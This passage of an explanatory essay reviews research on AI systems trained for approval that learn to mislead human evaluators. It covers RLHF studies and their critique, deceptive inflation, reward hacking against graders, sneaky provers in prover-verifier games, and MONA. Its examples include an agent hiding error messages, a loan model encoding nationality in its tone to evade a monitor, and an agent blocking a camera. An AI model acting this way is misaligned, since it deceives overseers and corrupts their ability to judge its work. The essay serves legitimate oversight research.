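Wen and colleagues also trained a comparison model on the true answers and tested it on 160 of the questions. It gave correct outputs more often and misled people much less. In programming, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated, so abstentions would have been a useful sign of errors. In question answering, training had not rewarded the model for explaining itself well. Its explanations were generally unconvincing, and people tended to choose "unsure".

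In question answering, people would probably have abstained more often on the accurate model's answers than on the persuasive model's. A developer who kept the model with fewer abstentions would have kept the less accurate one.

Evaluators sometimes doubt the ratings they get wrong. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people judging fallacious arguments tended to rate hasty generalizations, which draw a broad conclusion from a few cases, as fairly logical, but they were less sure of those ratings. Letting evaluators abstain might prevent such mistakes.

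A detector could in principle flag flawed outputs that people don't doubt. Wen and colleagues tried one that reads a model's internal activity. An earlier version had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but theirs did little better than chance on the model trained for approval.

### How realistic was the training?

Wen and colleagues described their training as standard practice. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and disagreed. During training, the software cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. In about 86–88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, not the story.

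The model therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Training could still reward arguments that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. Their trained models also each favored one letter, either A or B, and gave it about 98% of the time.

They then fixed the version with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed around 50%. The reward rose too, so there was no sign of reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward while doing worse at the real task.

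One of Chandna and colleagues' own tests casts doubt on their conclusion that the missing text entirely explained the reward hacking in this setting. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy dropped sharply but the reward hacking did not return, so the newer model or the new instructions must also have mattered. Either way, the original result seems fragile.

The original researchers replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They had neither told the model to deceive anyone nor directly rewarded deception, so they still consider the effect on people unintended. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They also pointed out that popular training software often cuts long inputs short.

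The reply is fair about intention, since a reward with loopholes is not an instruction to deceive, but it is less convincing about realism. A hurried person can still check a quotation against the passage, as the evaluators in the experiment could, whereas the reward model had nothing to check it against. An evaluator's lack of time also doesn't explain why the model itself should see only a tenth of the story. The original paper didn't mention either restriction.

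The human measurements still stand. People approved far more of the trained model's wrong answers, and often felt sure about them. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part of the study. But the experiment no longer shows that ordinary training has an effect this large, at least in question answering. The comparison model's result should also be read with caution, because that model probably trained on the same shortened stories, which could help explain why its explanations convinced so few people.

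The programming result is more reliable, because about two thirds of the problem descriptions fitted within the limit and the reward depended on running the program. But the software also limited programs to 384 tokens, which Chandna and colleagues suggest may have encouraged dense code. So we can't be confident that training for approval made the programs less readable. They did not rerun this task.

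### Too little doubt and too much

A reward model that never sees the story is an extreme case of an evaluator who sees only part of what happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem mathematically. Let G be the true value of what a system did, and G(obs) the value that the evaluator expects from what they could see. The evaluator can be wrong in two directions:

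- overestimation = max(0, G(obs) − G)
- underestimation = max(0, G − G(obs))

Training favours a high G(obs), and Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong, both compared with the truly best system. In **deceptive inflation**, the system looks better than the best one, and evaluators overestimate it more. In **overjustification**, evaluators underestimate the system less than the best one, but its true value is lower. For example, a doctoral student with an hour a week with their adviser could spend all of it proving how hard they worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

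Their central theorem says that a system which is best by the evaluator's judgment, but not truly best, must show at least one of the two. It assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator, and that the truly best system isn't also the best-looking one. The proof takes three steps:

1. The trained system looks better than the best one, but its true value is lower. The gap between apparent and true value, G(obs) − G, is therefore larger on average for the trained system.
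2. That gap equals overestimation minus underestimation.
3. So the trained system must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. More overestimation, together with looking better, is deceptive inflation. Less underestimation, together with a lower true value, is overjustification.

The amount of doubt helps determine which of the two occurs. In one example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages, so an evaluator who sees no message about a package may suspect a hidden failure. If the evaluator rarely suspects one, training teaches the assistant to hide its errors. In another example, the usual log shows nothing when an installation succeeds. If the evaluator is too suspicious of the silence, training teaches the assistant to produce long logs that nobody wants to read. In small simulations, the behaviour switched almost exactly where the theory predicted.

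The same thing could happen with bed plans. Suppose a plan with enough nurses is worth 1 and a plan with a weekend shortage is worth 0. When a plan doesn't mention staffing, the reviewer thinks there is a chance h that it has a shortage, and so rates it 1 − h. If a plan has a shortage, the optimizer can fix it by using fewer beds and include the staffing figures, which gives the plan a true value and a rating of 0.7. Leaving the shortage in and omitting the figures gets a higher rating if h is below 0.3.

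When a plan already has enough nurses, the optimizer can prove this with a long appendix, but that wastes reviewers' time and lowers the plan's value to 0.9. The appendix still earns more than silence if h is above 0.1. The optimizer hides shortages when the reviewer's h is 0.05, adds needless appendices when it is 0.5, and does both when it is 0.2.

Lang and colleagues don't include abstention in their model, but it is easy to add to this example. If reviewers abstain whenever a page leaves out staffing, the omission earns the abstention payoff a instead of 1 − h. The optimizer then hides a shortage only if a is above 0.7, and adds the appendix if a is below 0.9. A low payoff for unrated plans therefore stops the hiding but also leads the optimizer to add an appendix to every plan. This works only if reviewers notice that the staffing figures are missing, and the evaluators who believed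 invented statistics didn't notice anything wrong.

An ideal evaluator who knew exactly how the system behaved would not be fooled on average. People can partly learn how a system behaves from experience. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants gradually learned to correct for an AI's misleading confidence scores, even when higher confidence meant lower accuracy. Reviewers would find it harder to correct for a system that changes with every round of training, especially if nobody tells them which of their verdicts were wrong.

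Developers could also account for the evaluator's limited view during training. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small cases. The adjusted method found the best behaviour in three of them, while ordinary training never did. But the adjusted method needs an accurate model of what the evaluator believes, and more feedback doesn't always help. If an installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, the evaluator's choices can't show that they would value the two differently. Lang and colleagues suggest combining judgments based on a partial view, which take less effort, with more demanding ones based on a full view, much as the hospital could combine its reviewers with the panel.

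### Newer models and the missing comparison

More recent studies also find that approval can rise without a matching rise in quality. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On a test about marketplace products, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers measured. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an AI grader scored answers to medical and science questions during training. Scores from a weak grader rose sharply, while those from a more reliable panel rose much less and then levelled off. A stronger grader reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

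Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that this problem can't be detected from the training record alone. They study automatic checkers that accept every correct answer but also some wrong ones. Suppose a checker accepts 50% of answers at first, and 10% of those are wrong. Later it accepts 60%, and 30% of those are wrong. The acceptance rate has risen, but the share of all answers that are correct has fallen from 45% to 42%.

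The record would look the same if every accepted answer had been correct, because the checker would have given the same verdicts. In an experiment with a language model, Moya and colleagues used audits of some accepted answers to correct the training, which reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers. Letting evaluators abstain would add their doubts to the record, but it wouldn't help with wrong answers that nobody doubts.

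Doubts that do reach the training process can have unexpected effects. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two small language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". AI judges accepted or rejected each answer based on how likely they estimated it was to be correct. An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. At the default threshold of 50%, one judge accepted so many wrong answers that the models learned to answer every question, so Yue and Vance made the judges stricter.

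At the strictest setting, this judge accepted only answers to which it gave a probability above 98% of being correct. It gave "Rome" a probability of 96% as the capital of the Roman Republic, so that answer counted as wrong. One model correctly answered twelve training questions about the capitals of former states, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, on questions it had never trained on, the model refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had previously named correctly. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the model still got 94% of the refused capitals right.

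Changing only those twelve verdicts by hand, with a more lenient grader, raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%. The total number of refusals didn't reveal the problem, because the model refused about as often as one trained with equally strict but random rejections. A majority vote of five judges didn't help either, since the judges shared the same doubts.

By contrast, the judges' knowledge about individual answers hardly carried over to new questions, though preferences about form did. When a grader rewarded long answers, the trained models gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. This gives some reason to think that reviewers' preferences about presentation would carry over to a system's new plans more easily than their knowledge of which particular plans were good.

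The hospital's reviewers might be slightly less sure about plans that use the recovery unit. If the hospital treated every doubt as a rejection, the system might stop using that unit, even in plans that would have worked well. Recording the doubts as abstentions and leaving those plans out of training might avoid this, but Yue and Vance didn't test that, and leaving plans out gives the system the incentive to be opaque. Their judges were AI systems, and people's doubts may follow less regular patterns.

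No published study appears to have trained the same model with and without an "unsure" option for human raters and then tested whether it misled people. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) comes closest. It compares training on simple choices between two answers with training on annotations that also record how much the annotator hesitated. With the hesitation data, the reward model's accuracy rose from 74.2% to 78.9%, and the trained system's win rate against a baseline from 62.3% to 69.9%.

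Recorded doubts seem to contain useful information, but recording hesitation isn't the same as leaving a case unrated. A higher win rate could mean either better answers or more convincing ones.

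## Can training make plans easier to check, and not only easier to accept?

Training for approval rewards a convincing wrong answer as much as a convincing right one. Researchers have tried to change this by training the judge on misleading answers, having one model solve a problem and another explain the solution, and rewarding only steps that an overseer can tell in advance will be useful. None of these experiments let human judges abstain, so most claims about what abstention would add are inferences.

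### Practice against misleading solutions

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained language models on school mathematics problems with known answers. They first rewarded a model only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, covered several approaches to each problem and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately and more slowly than solutions from before the training.

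They then set up a game between a prover, which writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier, which scores how likely each solution is to be correct. Each round has three steps:

1. The verifier trains on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and learns to score the correct ones higher.
2. The prover receives one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role it should write incorrect ones that do.
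3. Solutions from both roles join the verifier's training data, and the next round starts with fresh copies of both models.

The prover's reward depends on how its solution's score compares with the average for similar attempts. If the score is below average, the reward is −1. If it is above average, the prover gains the difference when the solution fits the prover's role and loses that amount when it doesn't. The scores in this example are invented.

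| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, convincing | +0.8 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Incorrect, convincing | +0.4 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Correct, unconvincing | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Incorrect, unconvincing | −0.7 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover gains nothing from a correct solution that the verifier can't follow. The verifier has also trained on sneaky solutions, so it should give low scores to anything that resembles them. To score well, a correct solution therefore has to contain something that is hard to reproduce in a misleading one.

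Kirchner and colleagues also tried putting correctness first by giving the helpful prover the same low reward for every wrong solution, but this worked less well. The two roles soon wrote in different styles, which probably let the verifier tell them apart without checking the mathematics. A hospital that trained a verifier on misleading descriptions of bed plans could have the same problem. If every misleading description mentioned "spare capacity", the verifier might learn to look for that phrase instead of checking the number of nurses.

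### What hurried judges could tell

The verifiers became harder to fool. When Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers against them, the provers generally needed more training steps to find a weakness in verifiers from later rounds.

In the main human study, 75 people made 15,983 judgments, again with 45 seconds for each. They judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly as the rounds went on. By the end, its solutions were as legible as those from before training, and it solved far more problems, though fewer than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. A later paper reports accuracy of about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model.

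This is better evidence of legibility than a rise in approval would be, because people judged wrong solutions as well as right ones and the researchers knew which were which. But it comes from a single set of fairly easy problems and leaves out about a third of them, on which a model's attempts were all correct or all incorrect.

The judges had to choose "True" or "False" and guess if they ran out of time, so some of their correct answers were probably luck. A "cannot judge" button would have prevented some of these guesses and might have shown whether the training reduced people's doubts as well as their mistakes.

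People also seemed to get worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds. This was a pilot study in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness or practice may have affected the result. If the result holds, the method also produces a model that is good at misleading people, and developers would have to keep that model away from real decisions.

The verifier's size mattered too. Training produced weak provers that wrote repetitive nonsense when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's training compute, and accurate but hard-to-follow solutions when the verifier was as large as the prover. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that other settings would have fixed both problems. But if the gap in ability between prover and verifier matters, a method that works for today's reviewers and systems may stop working as the systems improve.

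### One model solves, another explains

The legibility tax may arise because a model has to find the answer and explain it in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues suggested training a second model to rewrite solutions, and Kim and Lee (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a solver only for correct answers and then left it unchanged. A translator learned to rewrite the solver's solutions to convince a smaller verifier without changing the answer. A sneaky translator received the true answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one.

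| Model | Problems answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the legibility tax almost disappeared. The comparison probably overstates the benefit, because the model in the ordinary game had to write its proof without reasoning first, and Kim and Lee say this may also have contributed to its low score. The translations generally became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did no human study, and nobody has tested whether people judge the translations more accurately.

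Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. That may be enough for arithmetic, but a description of a bed plan can reach the plan's conclusion and still leave out the weekend shortage. For example, "Spare capacity in the recovery unit absorbs the peaks" would pass. A hospital would need a stricter test, such as checking every staffing figure in the description against the full plan.

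A translator also has to defend whatever answer the solver chose. In the theoretical version of the game, this means misleading the verifier whenever the solver is wrong. Kim and Lee partly correct for this in training. If the solver's answer is wrong, a translation with an above-average score loses reward in proportion to how convincing it is. This correction requires known answers, and it still leaves some incentive to make wrong answers convincing, because a translation with a below-average score gets −2, while the most convincing of four loses at most about 1.7.

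### Approving one step at a time

In a prover-verifier game, the verifier judges a finished solution, but a system can also mislead people through a series of actions. Suppose an AI system manages the hospital's beds. In October it changes the format of the staffing reports so that weekend gaps no longer show. In January it sends overflow patients to the recovery unit. Each step looks harmless, but reviewers rate the second highly only because the first hid the staffing gaps.

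Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking. They work at Google DeepMind, and their method's name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It changes what counts towards the reward for a step:

- ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected later rewards
- MONA: reward now + the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be

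If the new report format raises January's reward from 0.5 to 0.9, ordinary training credits the extra 0.4 to the October step. Under MONA, the reward for that step depends only on the reviewer's forecast in October. A reviewer who sees no use in the new format will give it little approval, even if they don't suspect a trick.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards, but MONA did not credit a step for what happened after it.

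A language model wrote ten tests for a programming task and then a program that had to pass them. An AI rater checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the task. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its programs earned high rewards but did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the model earned less reward but wrote better programs.

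A model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model barely set off the monitor, but it learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and it decided accordingly. With MONA, changing the nationality on an application did not change the decisions.

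In a simple grid world, an agent earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the task after the first box, but the agent could block the camera's view and push in a second. Agents that planned far ahead did so, unlike the MONA agent. When the overseer's forecasts were very poor, the MONA agent had to plan a few steps ahead to finish the task at all, but some settings still produced good results without cheating.

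The loan experiment is the closest to the hospital's case, because the tone of a description carried information that its reader was not supposed to use. It also shows why approval should not depend on results. In another version, Farquhar and colleagues based their approval of each rewritten application on the decision a fixed copy of the model then made. The system again learned to put nationality into the tone, because the copy reacted to it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) starts from this problem, which is that MONA reverts to ordinary reinforcement learning as approval depends more on outcomes.

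### What MONA gives up

MONA also prevents a system from learning good strategies that people don't understand. In AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program's "Move 37" looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer asked to forecast its usefulness would probably have rejected it. A system trained with MONA may still find better steps than its overseer would have thought of, but the overseer has to recognise them as good.

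Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of January 2025, because they thought people could still detect and fix those systems' mistakes. That advice depended on the systems being weak and the stakes low, so it may not apply to much more capable systems.

MONA does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. Submitting a bed plan with its one-page description is a single step, so the system still gains from a misleading description. Farquhar and colleagues show formally that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later rewards but still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive. They recommend keeping each step small enough for overseers to evaluate accurately.

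They also warn that letting the agent explain a step before the overseer approves it can make single-step reward hacking more likely, probably because training can then shape the explanation as well as the step. If the October step came with a note about "harmonizing reports across wards", the reviewer might forecast a benefit that they would not have seen in the step itself. Explanations can still be worth having, but developers shouldn't assume that they only inform the reviewer.

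### A verifier that may decline

No published study appears to have added abstention to a prover-verifier game. In such a game, the correct answers are known, so abstentions could be scored differently for good and bad plans. The hospital could give an unrated good plan 0.6 and an unrated bad plan 0. The complicated plan, which half the reviewers rate and which scores 0.9 when rated, would then average 0.75, against 0.69 for the simpler plan. The bad plan would still score lower with an opaque description than with a clear one. Lowering the 0.6 would favour simpler plans, so the hospital's choice of that score would in effect set how large a legibility tax it accepts.

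*Audit-First VAPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of abstention during training. The researchers trained a small language model on school mathematics with an unreliable verifier. Their method used a verdict, consulted a second verifier or discarded the verdict, depending on how trustworthy it looked. They set the thresholds on cases with known answers, aiming to ensure that at most 8% of the verdicts they used would push the model in the wrong direction.

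| | Verdicts used | Wrong direction, among those used | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All verdicts used | 100% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Random verdicts discarded | 41% | 9.6% | 69.8% |
| Doubtful verdicts discarded or referred | 41% | 7.0% | 74.1% |

Discarding verdicts at random didn't help, so the gain came from choosing which to discard. When Hu and colleagues applied the old thresholds to a different set of problems, the error rate rose to 10.7%. They measured accuracy but not legibility, and did not report whether the model learned to write answers that the verifier would discard. Discarded verdicts leave the model unchanged, and treating them this way can reward opacity.

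Chen and colleagues, who gave different rewards to answers that a proof checker failed to confirm, also compared the checker with an AI judge. About 84.5% of the answers the checker confirmed were correct, compared with 75.9% of those the judge accepted. The checker failed to confirm 12% of correct answers, while the judge rejected 4%. Models trained with the checker scored 3.5 to 4 percentage points higher on mathematics. The two training methods differed in other ways too, but the result suggests that a model can still train well when its verifier withholds approval fairly often.

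Verifiers do not always abstain when they should. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) finds that AI judges use non-committal verdicts too rarely, and proposes that a separate component decide whether to act on a verdict. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026) tested several verifiers on more abstract records of an AI agent's work. The one that judged most directly still gave a verdict in 98.7% of cases, but it approved 41.3% of the work it had correctly rejected when it saw the original record. The other verifiers made this mistake less often, and the one that deliberated gave a verdict in only 67.3% of cases, down from 94.6%. These records were not written to mislead, so a reviewer may have even more reason to decline to rate a plan written by an AI trained to win approval.

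Developers can also train a verifier not to abstain. In *VeriCUA* (2026), a judge of AI agents that operate computers can run extra checks before it decides, and an unresolved verdict earns the lowest possible reward. Under Chow's rule, the judge should therefore always guess, because abstaining never earns more than an error. This may be sensible for a judge that can gather more evidence, but would be a poor way to train a stand-in for a reviewer who sees only one page.

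Training can also make a model abstain too often. With a heavy penalty for wrong answers, Bottman and Oblomkov's model abstained even on problems it had always solved before. It was answering questions, as in most research on abstention, but a verifier might be just as sensitive to the penalty.

### An approver who gives nothing to what she does not understand

MONA already relies on something close to abstention. It discourages opaque strategies because an overseer who sees no use in a step has no reason to approve it. A formal right to abstain would make this explicit. But if harmful steps can earn negative approval, giving unclear steps a 0 would reward opacity, because a harmful step would score higher when the overseer couldn't understand it. Blocking unrated plans can also reward opacity.

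Withholding approval also leaves the immediate reward in place. Suppose an opaque step earns 0.6 in immediate reward and no approval, while a step the overseer understands earns 0.2 in immediate reward and 0.3 in approval. The system will choose the opaque step because its total is 0.6 and the other step's is 0.5. To prevent this, the overseer would have to be able to withhold the immediate reward as well.

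Abstention could reduce what MONA gives up. An overseer who had to give a forecast would probably have marked Move 37 as bad, but answering "I don't understand this" would have flagged it for better-informed people. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that overseers could delegate forecasts to a research team or a prediction market. But they warn that traders might notice a hidden trick and bet on its success without mentioning it.

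A rule that gives a plan nothing when the overseer declines to rate it could hold back a lot of good work. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) let an AI verifier accept, reject or defer on stretches of an agent's work. On one set of tasks, longer stretches led to more deferrals but did not help the verifier tell good work from bad. If the system had stopped at every deferral, it would have held up 61% of the sound eight-step stretches and only 38% of the bad ones. This supports the advice to use small steps, because letting the overseer abstain doesn't make up for steps that are too large to judge.

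The rule would also make explanations more valuable to the optimizer. Suppose a reviewer who can't follow a step guesses 0.5, and a persuasive explanation raises her rating to 0.8, a gain of 0.3. If she instead gives 0 to steps she can't follow, the same explanation adds 0.8. An explanation that only seems to make sense of the step raises the rating just as much, so this kind of abstention needs some protection against misleading text.

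### Making real clarity the easier option

The three methods differ in what they do to make real clarity easier than polishing.

| | Judge trains on misleading cases | Needs known answers | Separate writer | Tested on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prover-verifier game | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, without abstention |
| Decoupled game | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| MONA | No | No | No | No |

Training a verifier on misleading cases makes it harder to fool with a polished but bad plan. Kirchner and colleagues measured this almost directly by counting the training steps a sneaky prover needed to convince the verifier. But retraining the verifier may not be enough. In one variant, the prover had no assigned role and was rewarded only for convincing the verifier, which then learned from the results. The verifiers became somewhat harder to fool, but people judged solutions from later rounds no more accurately.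 This result comes from the flawed pilot, so it is weak evidence that the prover's reward must also depend on the right answer.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a training method that doesn't need known correct answers. It finds responses that a reward model scores highly and trains the model to score them lower, while still fitting people's recorded preferences. This should reduce the reward for polished text that no one has checked, but it might also reduce the reward for a good plan that differs from anything people have rated.

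The hospital's main obstacle is getting known answers. A panel that spends a week on each plan would need almost ten years to judge 500 plans, and Kirchner and colleagues used many thousands of problems. The hospital could get some known answers with less work by planting flaws, such as removing the weekend nurses from a plan the panel has already approved, but that would train the verifier only on flaws someone had thought of. Training without known answers isn't a good alternative, because Moya and colleagues proved that, for automatic checkers, wrongly accepted answers can't in general be detected from the training record alone.

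Using a separate writer makes real clarity cheaper, because the planner no longer has to give up a good plan to make the page readable. It probably makes polishing cheaper as well. The hospital could counter this by rewarding the writer when reviewers reach the panel's verdict, whether or not they approve the plan. Suppose the panel rates a bad plan 0.2, and the writer earns 1 minus the gap between a reviewer's rating and the panel's, or 0.5 if the reviewer abstains. With the ratings and abstention rates from the earlier example, the three descriptions would earn:

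- opaque: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60
- clear: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95
- polished: 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.41

The clear description now earns the highest reward, even though the plan is bad. Abstentions would lower only the writer's reward, so they would not push the planner towards simple plans. The planner would need a separate reward based on the panel's verdict.

The loan experiment suggests how this could go wrong. The writer might learn to describe good plans warmly and bad ones coolly, and reviewers who noticed the tone would reach the right verdict without checking anything. They would rarely abstain, and their accuracy would look excellent until a writer used the warm tone for a bad plan. Training with misleading descriptions could prevent this, because reviewers would learn that tone doesn't indicate a plan's quality and look for the number of nurses instead.
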